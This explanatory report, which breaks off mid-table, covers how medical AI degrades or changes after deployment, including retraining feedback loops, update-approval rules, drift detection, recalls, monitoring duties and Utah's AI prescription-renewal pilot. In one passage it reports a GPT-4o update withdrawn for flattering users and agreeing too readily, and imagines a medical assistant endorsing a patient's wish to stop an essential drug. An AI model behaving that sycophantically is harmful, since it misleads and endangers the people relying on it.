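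Evidence from a program in real use suggests a milder problem. Since 2020, CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when patients on medical wards are likely to deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) estimated how often the program prevented a deterioration by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' records after 100 consecutive alarms. They then simulated retraining with a range of prevention rates, of which 10% was closest to what they had observed. The prevented events lowered the AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, though the losses accumulated.

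This is a much smaller loss than Vaid and colleagues found, even though the alarms in the Toronto simulation worked twice as often. The result probably depends heavily on the model, the patients and the assumptions about neglect, so a hospital would need its own estimate before retraining. Colacci and colleagues suggest leaving out patients who had an alarm but did not deteriorate. This removes the patients the program saved, but it also removes every false alarm, which the model needs to learn from.

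### False alarms that come true

A wrong prediction can also cause the event it predicts. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied how clinicians who follow an imperfect model alter the data that later models learn from. In one example, a program wrongly labels an intensive care patient as terminally ill, doctors switch to comfort care, and the patient dies. The record appears to confirm the prediction, and a model retrained on it will be more confident about similar patients.

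The same team measured this effect in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They trained a model on past intensive care records to predict death within 48 hours and updated it every year. In the worst case, which they used to represent fully autonomous decisions, every false alarm entered the records as a death.

Even a low rate of false alarms can badly distort the data used for an update if the event is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients die and the program raises a false alarm for 1% of the survivors, the records will contain about ten false deaths alongside the ten real ones. About half of the deaths the next version learns from will be the previous version's mistakes.

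In the simulation, the threshold with the best initial balance of missed deaths and false alarms had a false alarm rate of 19%, but a stricter threshold with a 9% rate generally led to better models after the first few years. Simple models also deteriorated less than complex ones, which fitted the false records too closely. When people corrected a random half of the errors, a model with a 20% false alarm rate deteriorated less than one with a 10% rate and no correction. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas people also corrected some errors the model made confidently.

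Missed disease can have the same effect. Suppose an eye-screening program misses disease in a patient whom no doctor examines, and the clinic's records list that patient as healthy. A model that learned from those records would become more likely to miss the same signs. IDx-DR avoids this because it is locked, and the company tested its updates against expert readings from the original trial.

Ordinary checks may miss the problem, because the model will seem stable or even improved when the hospital compares the model's predictions with the corrupted records. A shadow deployment cannot reveal it either, since nobody acts on the model's errors.

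### Small losses that add up

A new version may be allowed to perform slightly worse than the old one, because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. Suppose the permitted loss is 2 percentage points and the first version detects 90% of cases. The second may then detect 88% and the third 86%. After five updates the program may detect only 80%, although every version passed its test. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, in which a new drug sometimes only has to be about as good as the last.

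Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several rules for approving updates. An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity over the comparison version and lowered neither by more than 5 points. The rules differed in which earlier versions they compared the update with.

The strictest rule below required an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 consecutive rounds. Each test used up part of this allowance. For example, ten tests that each had a 2% chance of approving a bad update would exhaust it, and the maker would have to wait for old tests to fall outside the 15-round window before testing another update.

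The table gives the sensitivity of the approved version at the end of three simulations.

| Rule | Proposed updates slowly get worse | Proposed updates improve, then fall and rise | The maker retrains on more and more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No updates** | 79% | 70% | 57% |
| **Compare with the latest approved version** | 72% | 80% | 96% |
| **Compare with the first version** | 78% | 75% | 96% |
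| **Compare with every approved version and limit errors** | 78% | 80% | 95% |

In the first simulation, proposed updates alternated between lowering sensitivity by 2.5 points while raising specificity by 1.25 points, and doing the reverse. Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed both measures to fall by about 7 points. Comparing it only with the first version prevented this, but in the second simulation it allowed later updates to undo much of the improvement from earlier ones. Comparing each update with every approved version avoided both problems.

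In update plans, the FDA asks makers to compare each new version with the original and the latest version. These comparisons prevent performance from falling far below the original, but a program that had improved from 70% to 80% could still slip back towards 70% in small steps. A maker could prevent this by also comparing each new version with the best earlier one.

The third simulation is the most favourable to updating. The maker began with only 20 patients and had a lot to learn, so a ban on updates would have been by far the most harmful rule. The strict rule delayed improvements but prevented few of them.

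These results depend on the patients staying much the same. When the researchers simulated changes in the patients large enough to keep reversing which version was better, the strict rule approved updates that looked good when tested but were worse on average. Over the whole run, sensitivity averaged 69% with this rule and 71% with no updates. This weakness matters because changing patients are a main reason to update a model. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), tries to design rules for such changes. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could review the program thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic rules for the updates in between.

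### Better on average but wrong in new places

An update can reduce a program's own errors and still lead to more errors in the clinic. Suppose a program reads 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, and a radiologist has learned which kinds of film it gets wrong. The radiologist checks and corrects those ten and accepts the rest, so all 100 reports are right. An update then fixes eight of the ten errors but misreads five films that the old version read correctly, which raises the program's score to 93. The radiologist still checks the ten familiar films and accepts the other 90, so five reports are now wrong.

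An update is compatible with its predecessor if it stays right where the old version was right. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested updates in three high-stakes fields and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible ones. They also retrained with a penalty for new errors. According to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, this could make an update more compatible without a significant loss of accuracy, at least up to a point.

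Hatherley also cites Bansal and colleagues as evidence that an update can disrupt people's work with a model. In their test on a research platform called CAJA, the disruptive update came after 75 rounds of a task. An experiment on such a platform cannot show how large the effect would be among radiologists, who have more at stake and more training.

*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem by comparing versions of a model on the same emergency patients. The study covered 78,475 visits to one US emergency department. The original model used information such as age and vital signs to predict which patients the hospital would admit. One update was ordinary retraining, and the other also used any laboratory results available three hours after the patient arrived. Each model put the 20% of patients with the highest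 predicted risk on an alert list.

| | Ordinary retraining | Update with laboratory results | Same update, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All admitted patients on the list** | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| **Admitted patients with laboratory results** | 37.5% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| **Admitted patients without laboratory results** | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| **Alerts that were correct** | 80.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |

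The laboratory results raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.80, and the list included more of the admitted patients overall. But it included far fewer of the admitted patients who had not yet had results. In a typical test set, the list included 167 of 889 such patients after ordinary retraining but only 38 after the new update. The drop was similar at a second hospital, from 22.6% to 4.9%.

The main reason was that doctors tend to test sicker patients first, so the model learned to treat missing results as a sign of lower risk, which is correct on average. The hospital admitted 22.7% of the untested patients. The model had predicted 33.9% after ordinary retraining and predicted 26.7% after the new update, so the change would have looked like an improvement in a calibration check. But the updated model ranked the untested patients no better than before and was a poor guide to which of them were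 ill.

The loss affected every group of patients that the researchers examined. At the first hospital, it was proportionally largest for patients covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Their share on the list fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

Siddappa and colleagues tried a training method that penalises new errors in the ranking, but it recovered only part of the loss. They got much better results with a simpler method, setting separate thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results so that the untested patients kept the share of alerts they had under ordinary retraining. Overall performance hardly fell, though untested Black patients at the first hospital still did somewhat worse than under ordinary retraining.

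For every admitted patient without laboratory results who lost a place on the list, about three admitted patients with results gained one. This could still be a bad exchange if the list is meant to find people whom nobody has examined properly. The study cannot show whether it was, because it used past records and no clinician acted on the lists. Admission also depends partly on a doctor's decision, so it is not a direct measure of illness.

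### New versions of language models

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. GPT-4 did worse partly because the June version responded less well to a request to reason step by step. A company whose product relied on that instruction could have lost accuracy even if it kept the instruction the same.

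Comparing two versions can miss changes between them, so *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 standard tests at daily and monthly intervals.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its formal tests and user trials had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off. A medical AI assistant with the same fault might pass an exam in medicine and then support a patient's wish to stop taking an essential drug.

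Both episodes involve old models, but a company that rents a model can protect itself from similar surprises by pinning the version, so that its product keeps using one dated release while the company tests the next. If problems appear after the company moves to the new release, it can switch back. The product's prompt and the documents it searches can still change while the version is pinned.

The protection also ends when the supplier retires the old release. The company must then move to another model by the supplier's deadline, even if the replacement has failed its tests. If it cannot fix the problem in time, it has to change supplier, which is an even bigger change, or take the product away from patients. The company could avoid the deadline by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, but it would then have to maintain the model itself. Whichever it chooses, a long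 notice period is very useful, and the FDA has asked how contracts could secure one.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

A product can also improve after launch without a new model. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses an assistant called AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians access to the tool.

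Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

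Penda changed the tool during its first month in use. Clinicians complained about irrelevant alerts, so Penda rewrote the tool's instructions to stop it from asking for tests the clinics could not perform. Staff who watched clinicians at work also found that replies often arrived too late to be useful. Testing before launch had not revealed this, because the delay grew with the number of people using the tool at once. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to less than three seconds.

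The benefit was larger after that month, but the software changes may not be the reason. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians in the comparison group, whose alerts the system recorded but did not show. From March 2025, Penda coached clinicians individually, appointed experienced users to help their colleagues and told each clinician how they compared with others. By then, the clinicians had also had more practice with the tool. The study cannot separate the effects of the software changes from those of the added support and practice. It also did not test a model update, because GPT-4o remained the default model.

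AI Consult shows how much a product's performance can depend on details outside the model. Penda designed it so that another model could easily replace GPT-4o, but the line between a yellow and a red alert depends on instructions and examples that Penda adjusted while using GPT-4o. A replacement might answer medical questions better and still mark a dangerous prescription yellow, and a busy clinician might never open that warning. Clinicians also adapted to the tool. The share of visits in which it initially raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as they learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged, so Penda would need to test a new model with its clinicians as well as on their old notes.

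## Can falling performance be detected in time, and by whom?

Update plans, continual learning and supervised licences all depend on somebody noticing when a system gets worse. Locked models also need monitoring, because some decline as the hospitals using them change. Staff can monitor a system's inputs, its outputs, or how often those outputs prove correct. Only the last measures accuracy directly, and it is usually the slowest.

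### Inputs, outputs and confirmed diagnoses

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs by comparing recent patients' data with an earlier sample. It might track patients' average age, the share of missing blood tests or the make of scanner. This can expose some faults within days. When a Boston hospital switched to new diagnosis codes in 2015, counting the codes that the sepsis models had never seen would have revealed the problem almost at once. But many changes in the inputs do no harm, and some harmful changes may not show up in the inputs, such as a treatment that makes an old warning sign less dangerous.

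The hospital monitors outputs by tracking the program's scores or counting its alarms. This takes little work and doesn't require diagnoses. A count would have shown the surge in alarms from Epic's sepsis program in 2020, but not its cause. Accuracy can also fall while the number of alarms stays the same, if the program misses more sick patients and flags more healthy ones.

Comparing the program's results with confirmed diagnoses avoids these problems, but diagnoses can take a long time. The Norwegian mammogram study had to allow about two years for cancers to appear. A patient cleared by an eye-screening program is not due for another examination for 12 months. If a hospital follows up only the patients the program flags, it can calculate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity, because it never finds the patients the program missed. It could pay specialists to check a random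 sample of cleared patients.

Treatment can also make a program look less accurate than it is. Suppose a program correctly warns of 90 out of 100 patients who are about to deteriorate, and doctors prevent half of those 90 deteriorations. The records will then show 45 deteriorations with a warning and 10 without one, so the program's sensitivity will appear to be 82% rather than 90%. Feedback loops of this kind can also spoil retraining.

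### Eight months to notice a ten-point fall

Even with prompt and accurate diagnoses, a hospital may need a lot of patients to notice a serious decline. Suppose a program's sensitivity was 90% when it was tested and has since fallen to 80%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of confirmed cases is:

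n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much the result varies by chance at each level of sensitivity. With 69 cases, a program whose sensitivity was still 90% would miss about 7, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 80% would miss about 14. The hospital could reasonably investigate if it counted 12 misses.

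These 69 must all be patients who have the disease. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 3,450 patients, which takes about eight months at 100 a week. By then the program will have missed about seven people it would previously have detected. Smaller declines take much longer to detect.

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Patients needed if 2% have the disease | Time at 100 patients a week |
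|---|---|---|---|
| **90% to 70%** | About 20 | About 1,000 | 10 weeks |
| **90% to 80%** | About 69 | About 3,450 | 8 months |
| **90% to 85%** | About 253 | About 12,650 | Nearly two and a half years |

Any wait for a diagnosis adds to this. The calculation also assumes that the hospital tests once, on patients seen after the fall. But nobody knows when a fall will begin, so the hospital has to keep checking. If it ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

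A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is designed for repeated checks. It keeps a running total that rises when the program misses a case and falls when it detects one, but never drops below zero. An unusual run of misses pushes the total over a limit. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study from September 2026, lists several projects that have applied such charts to medical AI.

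Hospitals could also pool their results. Ten similar hospitals together would see 69 cases in less than four weeks. Pooling works well if the maker has released a faulty update to all of them. If performance falls at only one hospital, for example because it has bought a new scanner, results from the other nine will dilute the signal, so somebody also has to check each hospital's results separately.

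### Drift tests on chest X-rays

Because diagnoses are slow to arrive, researchers have tried to detect trouble from inputs and outputs alone. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested four ways of monitoring a program that looks for 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays. They used 239,235 X-rays that a hospital system near Toronto took between 2016 and 2020.

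One method tracked the program's accuracy against answers that other software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Another reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers and tested whether recent images differed from older ones. A third applied the same statistical test to the program's 14 predictions, and the last combined images and predictions.

COVID-19 gave the researchers a natural experiment. Radiologists could see that the X-rays had changed, because a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches on both lungs had become more common and patients with other illnesses were staying away. The program's average AUC hardly changed. The combined test detected the change in the X-rays, but with a delay. It compared 500 images from one month with 500 from an earlier month, with a one-month gap between them.

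Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, but a hospital mainly cares about drift that harms patients. A stable AUC might mean that the change was harmless for this program, in which case the alarm would have wasted staff time. It might also mean that the average over 14 abnormalities hid a problem. In the researchers' other experiments, changing the mix of hospital sites moved overall scores by less than 3%, but scores for individual abnormalities by more. Those individual scores were also noisy, so a hospital that watched all of them would have to investigate many chance variations.

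The researchers also altered the mix of patients. With samples of 4,000 images, the combined test detected the change when they replaced 5% of a sample with images of patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%. Older people already made up 62% of the patients, so adding more of them changed the mix less, but the researchers could not explain all the differences between groups. A hospital that relied on this test might learn about a change among its older patients later than one among its younger patients.

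Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers increased the share of men, 4,000 images were enough to detect a 40% replacement, but 500 were never enough. A large radiology provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one may need months. At small providers, which have the fewest specialists to notice a problem themselves, a drift test can therefore be almost as slow as waiting for diagnoses.

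Even so, hospitals can use drift tests to decide when to pay for a proper check of accuracy and to see when their existing checks are out of date. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks the program on 90 men and 10 women every month because nine in ten of its patients used to be men. If most of its patients are now women, and the program is less accurate for women, the monthly result will stay the same while the program makes more mistakes.

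### Separating harmful change from harmless change

Later work has focused on the difference between a change in the data and a loss of accuracy. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should test for the two separately, using methods that need few confirmed diagnoses. They describe current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, says that most studies detect shifts without testing whether they affect performance, and that most repair methods apply a standard correction without identifying the cause. If the cause is a broken data feed, for example, retraining the model would be the wrong response.

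*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes monitoring how often several models disagree. Models that fit the original patients about equally well can still give different answers for new ones. If they begin to disagree much more often than before, the training data probably did not settle the answer for patients like these, and the hospital should check the program's accuracy. The paper reports a test on records from a hospital's internal medicine patients and describes the method as well suited to clinical use. The method should raise fewer alarms over harmless changes than a test that reacts to any difference in the data. But if the same symptoms now lead to a different outcome, the models may all agree and all be wrong, which only confirmed outcomes can reveal.

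Other systems combine several signals. CheXstray, which the FAMOS study describes, merges the technical information attached to each X-ray, the program's predictions and a numerical summary of the image into one measure of drift. A single measure is easier to watch than dozens, but staff still have to find out why it changed. According to the FAMOS study, few recent reports describe monitoring in routine operation, so most of the evidence still comes from experiments on stored data.

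### Monitoring language models

Input tests are harder to apply to a language model. Its training data are vast and often secret, so a hospital has no original group of patients to compare with its own. One model may also do dozens of jobs, and few hospitals could check each job separately.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the model abilities that several tasks rely on. In its example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare instructions for patients going home. Staff report missing information in each task, but too rarely to suggest a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it discovers that the model omits information whenever its input exceeds a certain length, so the hospital can fix the problem in all three tasks by shortening the input.

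Pooling results across jobs can make a fault easier to detect. Suppose a change of model raises the rate of serious omissions from 2% to 4%. A reviewer who checked 100 documents from one job would typically find four omissions instead of two, which could easily be chance. Across 300 documents from three jobs, there would be about 12 instead of 6, which is less likely to be chance. Pooling would not help if the fault affected only one job, and Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring.

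One paper proposes that another language model could screen most outputs, with people reviewing the ones it flags and periodically checking the screening model itself. The paper also warns that a hospital may not know when a vendor has updated a model, and advises testing related models when one has a fault. It does not measure how quickly the proposed method would find real faults.

A hospital can look for unannounced updates by repeatedly asking a model the same questions. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, a study from May 2026, tested this approach on ChatGPT 5.4 by making it choose between two sensitive concepts under a fixed prompt. The model gave the same answer every time a pair was repeated, though different wording had some effect. A later change in its answers would therefore be unlikely to be due to chance. However,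 the study covered only one model in one session, so it did not show that the panel would detect a real update.

### What recalls and adverse event reports reveal

If hospitals and manufacturers reliably detected failures, some of those failures should appear in official records. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for US recalls of 950 AI devices and found 182, involving 60 of the devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

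Makers began 43% of the recalls within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that many of the faults were present at launch, as with Epic's sepsis model, and that better testing might have found them. Devices with no reported clinical validation were also more likely to be recalled. But many of the devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. The figures may also miss slow declines in performance, either because nobody noticed them or because the maker corrected them with an update it did not label a recall.

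*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. Of the 43, 14 were standalone software and 29 combined software with equipment, so recall figures for "AI devices" may partly reflect faulty hardware.

Ren and colleagues also searched US adverse event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. About half of the recalled devices therefore had no warning in these public reports. Devices without a clinical study were recalled more often than those with one (7.8% against 2.6%), but the estimates were very uncertain after adjustment for other differences.

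The US adverse event reports have serious gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a study of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a phone app. The researchers say that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their table the four largest product types account for only 82%. Either way, most devices had few reports or none. The high counts do not show that the two products are unsafe, because the database does not record how often people use each device, and their makers may report more diligently.

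None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. Without these details, an investigator cannot tell whether a program failed at one hospital or after a particular update. Both reported deaths involved users of the glucose meter, and nothing in the reports suggests that the meter was to blame.

A more basic difficulty is that the form is for reporting a death, an injury or a malfunction. A program that now misses 20% of cases instead of 10% has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, and each missed patient looks like an ordinary error of the kind expected from the maker's trial. A doctor who reports one missed tumour cannot tell from it that the rate has doubled, because that requires counting misses across many patients.

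### Who should do the work

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked for methods already in wide clinical use for measuring AI devices' performance and detecting drift. The agency also asked what should trigger a closer examination, how to combine human review with automated checks, and where the data should come from. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

More than 100 responses arrived, and the main groups each wanted others to do more. MedTech Dive reports that the American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to be given duties ranging from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, because some hospitals, particularly rural ones, lack the staff to monitor AI. AdvaMed, which represents device companies, called existing quality rules "robust" and warned against duplicating them. Another industry group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, suggested that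 locked models might need no monitoring after release. The evidence on ageing models does not support this, because a hospital's new coding system can make a locked model perform badly.

Patients raised harms that accuracy figures don't measure. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed to extra visits, extra tests and distress when a device is wrong. The FDA's request created no new duties. By August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter, the agency was again asking how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others, this time for generative AI.

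Makers are well placed to pool results from many hospitals, and they know what they have changed. But they depend on hospitals for diagnoses, and have little commercial reason to look for faults in their own products. A review that Dolin and colleagues cite found that only 9% of the AI tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release.

A foundation model's supplier knows about its own updates before anyone else but usually has no access to patient outcomes. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the supplier's model can affect when a product refuses to answer, while the device maker may know little about how the model works. The supplier can help most by announcing each change early enough for the device maker to test it.

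Hospitals have the patients and diagnoses needed to check how well a model performs. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals in an official 2024 US survey used predictive AI within their electronic records. Most of these hospitals said they checked at least some of their models, but fewer said they checked all or most of them.

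| Local check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 82% | 71% |
| **Bias** | 74% | 57% |
| **Monitoring after launch** | 79% | 58% |

These figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do, because hospitals reported on their own practices, only about half of those invited replied, and a single check a year could count as monitoring. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same survey with a slightly different group of hospitals. A third of the hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks for most of those models, and 28% of that third were already using generative AI.

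Three-quarters of the hospitals studied by Chang and colleagues reported that several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. Sharing responsibility may bring in more expertise, or it may let each group assume that another is monitoring the AI. The title of an interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, refers to the second possibility. Its participants commonly said that models had drifted or had failed for some groups of patients.

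The work of monitoring is also growing quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it, 85% had tools from companies other than their records supplier. A hospital with ten products from six vendors may have ten sets of outputs to check and little say over when the products change.

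### Regulators and academic hospitals

Regulators can require monitoring without doing it themselves. The European Union's device regulation requires makers to collect and review safety data throughout a device's life, in proportion to its risk. A maker that takes corrective action over a safety problem must also send users a field safety notice, the kind that Ren and colleagues searched for. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 adds a monitoring system for high-risk AI and requires organisations that use this AI to watch how it works and tell the maker about risks.

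European law is therefore clearer than American practice about who has a duty, but not about how to fulfil it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* observes that neither the FDA nor European authorities specify methods for detecting performance drift. A maker could comply by counting complaints, which would reveal little about patients whom its program had wrongly cleared. A rule could instead require makers to state the smallest fall in performance they intend to detect and how long detecting it will take. The maker of the program in the eight-month example would then have to justify that delay or find more hospitals to shorten it.

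Some hospitals build their own models and so have the duties of both maker and user. Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb wants such models neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, and that three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

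Letting an academic hospital monitor its own model makes sense because it can connect the model's predictions to its patients' diagnoses and correct the model without waiting for a vendor. But the hospital would be judging its own work, and it might need months or years to see enough cases to detect a fall in performance. The rules would be stronger if they required an outside check and let hospitals with similar models combine their results. They should also state when a hospital that shares its model with others becomes a supplier.

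### Software outside the device rules

US law does not class some decision-support tools for health professionals as medical devices, so device monitoring rules do not apply to them. The FDA updated its guidance on these tools in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency considers whether a tool supports or replaces a professional's judgement, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

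A tool that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor, and shows the test results and guideline behind the suggestion, could therefore fall outside the rules. A tool that gave the same advice from an unexplained score would be less likely to qualify for this exclusion. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so software that reads mammograms or chest X-rays remains a device even if a radiologist checks every result. It also does not cover advice to patients, because they are not health professionals.

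The exclusion is based on the assumption that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation will catch a bad one. A doctor may catch a single obvious mistake this way, but not a gradual rise in mistakes across thousands of patients. If the tool is not a device, the device rules don't require its maker to report such a rise to the FDA, and the hospital may be the only organisation able to notice it.

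General-purpose chatbots are outside the rules for a different reason. Whether software is a device depends largely on the purpose its maker intends, and companies do not sell these chatbots to diagnose or treat disease. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were outside the FDA's purview, and that the agency had also loosened some limits on what counts as a wellness product. Covington found that the August discussion paper did not further explain which generative AI functions are devices.

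This gives companies a reason to be careful how they describe their products. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a US think tank, says that some makers avoid medical claims or present their tools as wellness products to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

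Many people use chatbots for health, whether or not the products are labelled for it. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee of a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. Some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The same foundation model could give the same bad advice through both an authorised therapy product and a general chatbot. Under device law, only the therapy product's maker would have to report any serious injuries to the FDA.

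## Does doctors' review make autonomous systems safe?

Monitoring usually reveals a system's mistakes only after they have affected patients. A doctor who checks each decision before it takes effect can stop a mistake in time, but the checking uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. Utah is trying to avoid this by having doctors review every decision at first and fewer later, much as the proposals to license AI would. Whether this is safe depends on how many cases the doctors review and how good they are at noticing a machine's mistakes.

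### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. It was the first such program that any US state had approved, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

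A patient who wants to renew a prescription proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records. It then asks whether the drug still works and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the request to a doctor. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician in person or remotely.

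The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, and the state published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It allows 192 medicines, from vitamins and contraceptives to drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

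That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that usually requires regular blood tests. The memorandum proposed requiring recent blood tests from people who take the blood thinner apixaban or the diuretic chlorthalidone. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

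Under the signed agreement, doctors' review shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| **Two** | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| **Three** | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals |

Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review 250 renewals in each drug class during the first phase, but the agreement specifies the first 250 patients in total. The state later changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once patients have received 250 prescriptions from that group and the office approves the move. If the groups match the nine classes in the original list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

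The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often its doctors agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate. Legion Health, which runs a similar pilot for mental health drugs, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

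| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed** | 655 |
| **AI recommended renewal, and only the second doctor agreed** | 43 |
| **AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed** | 22 |
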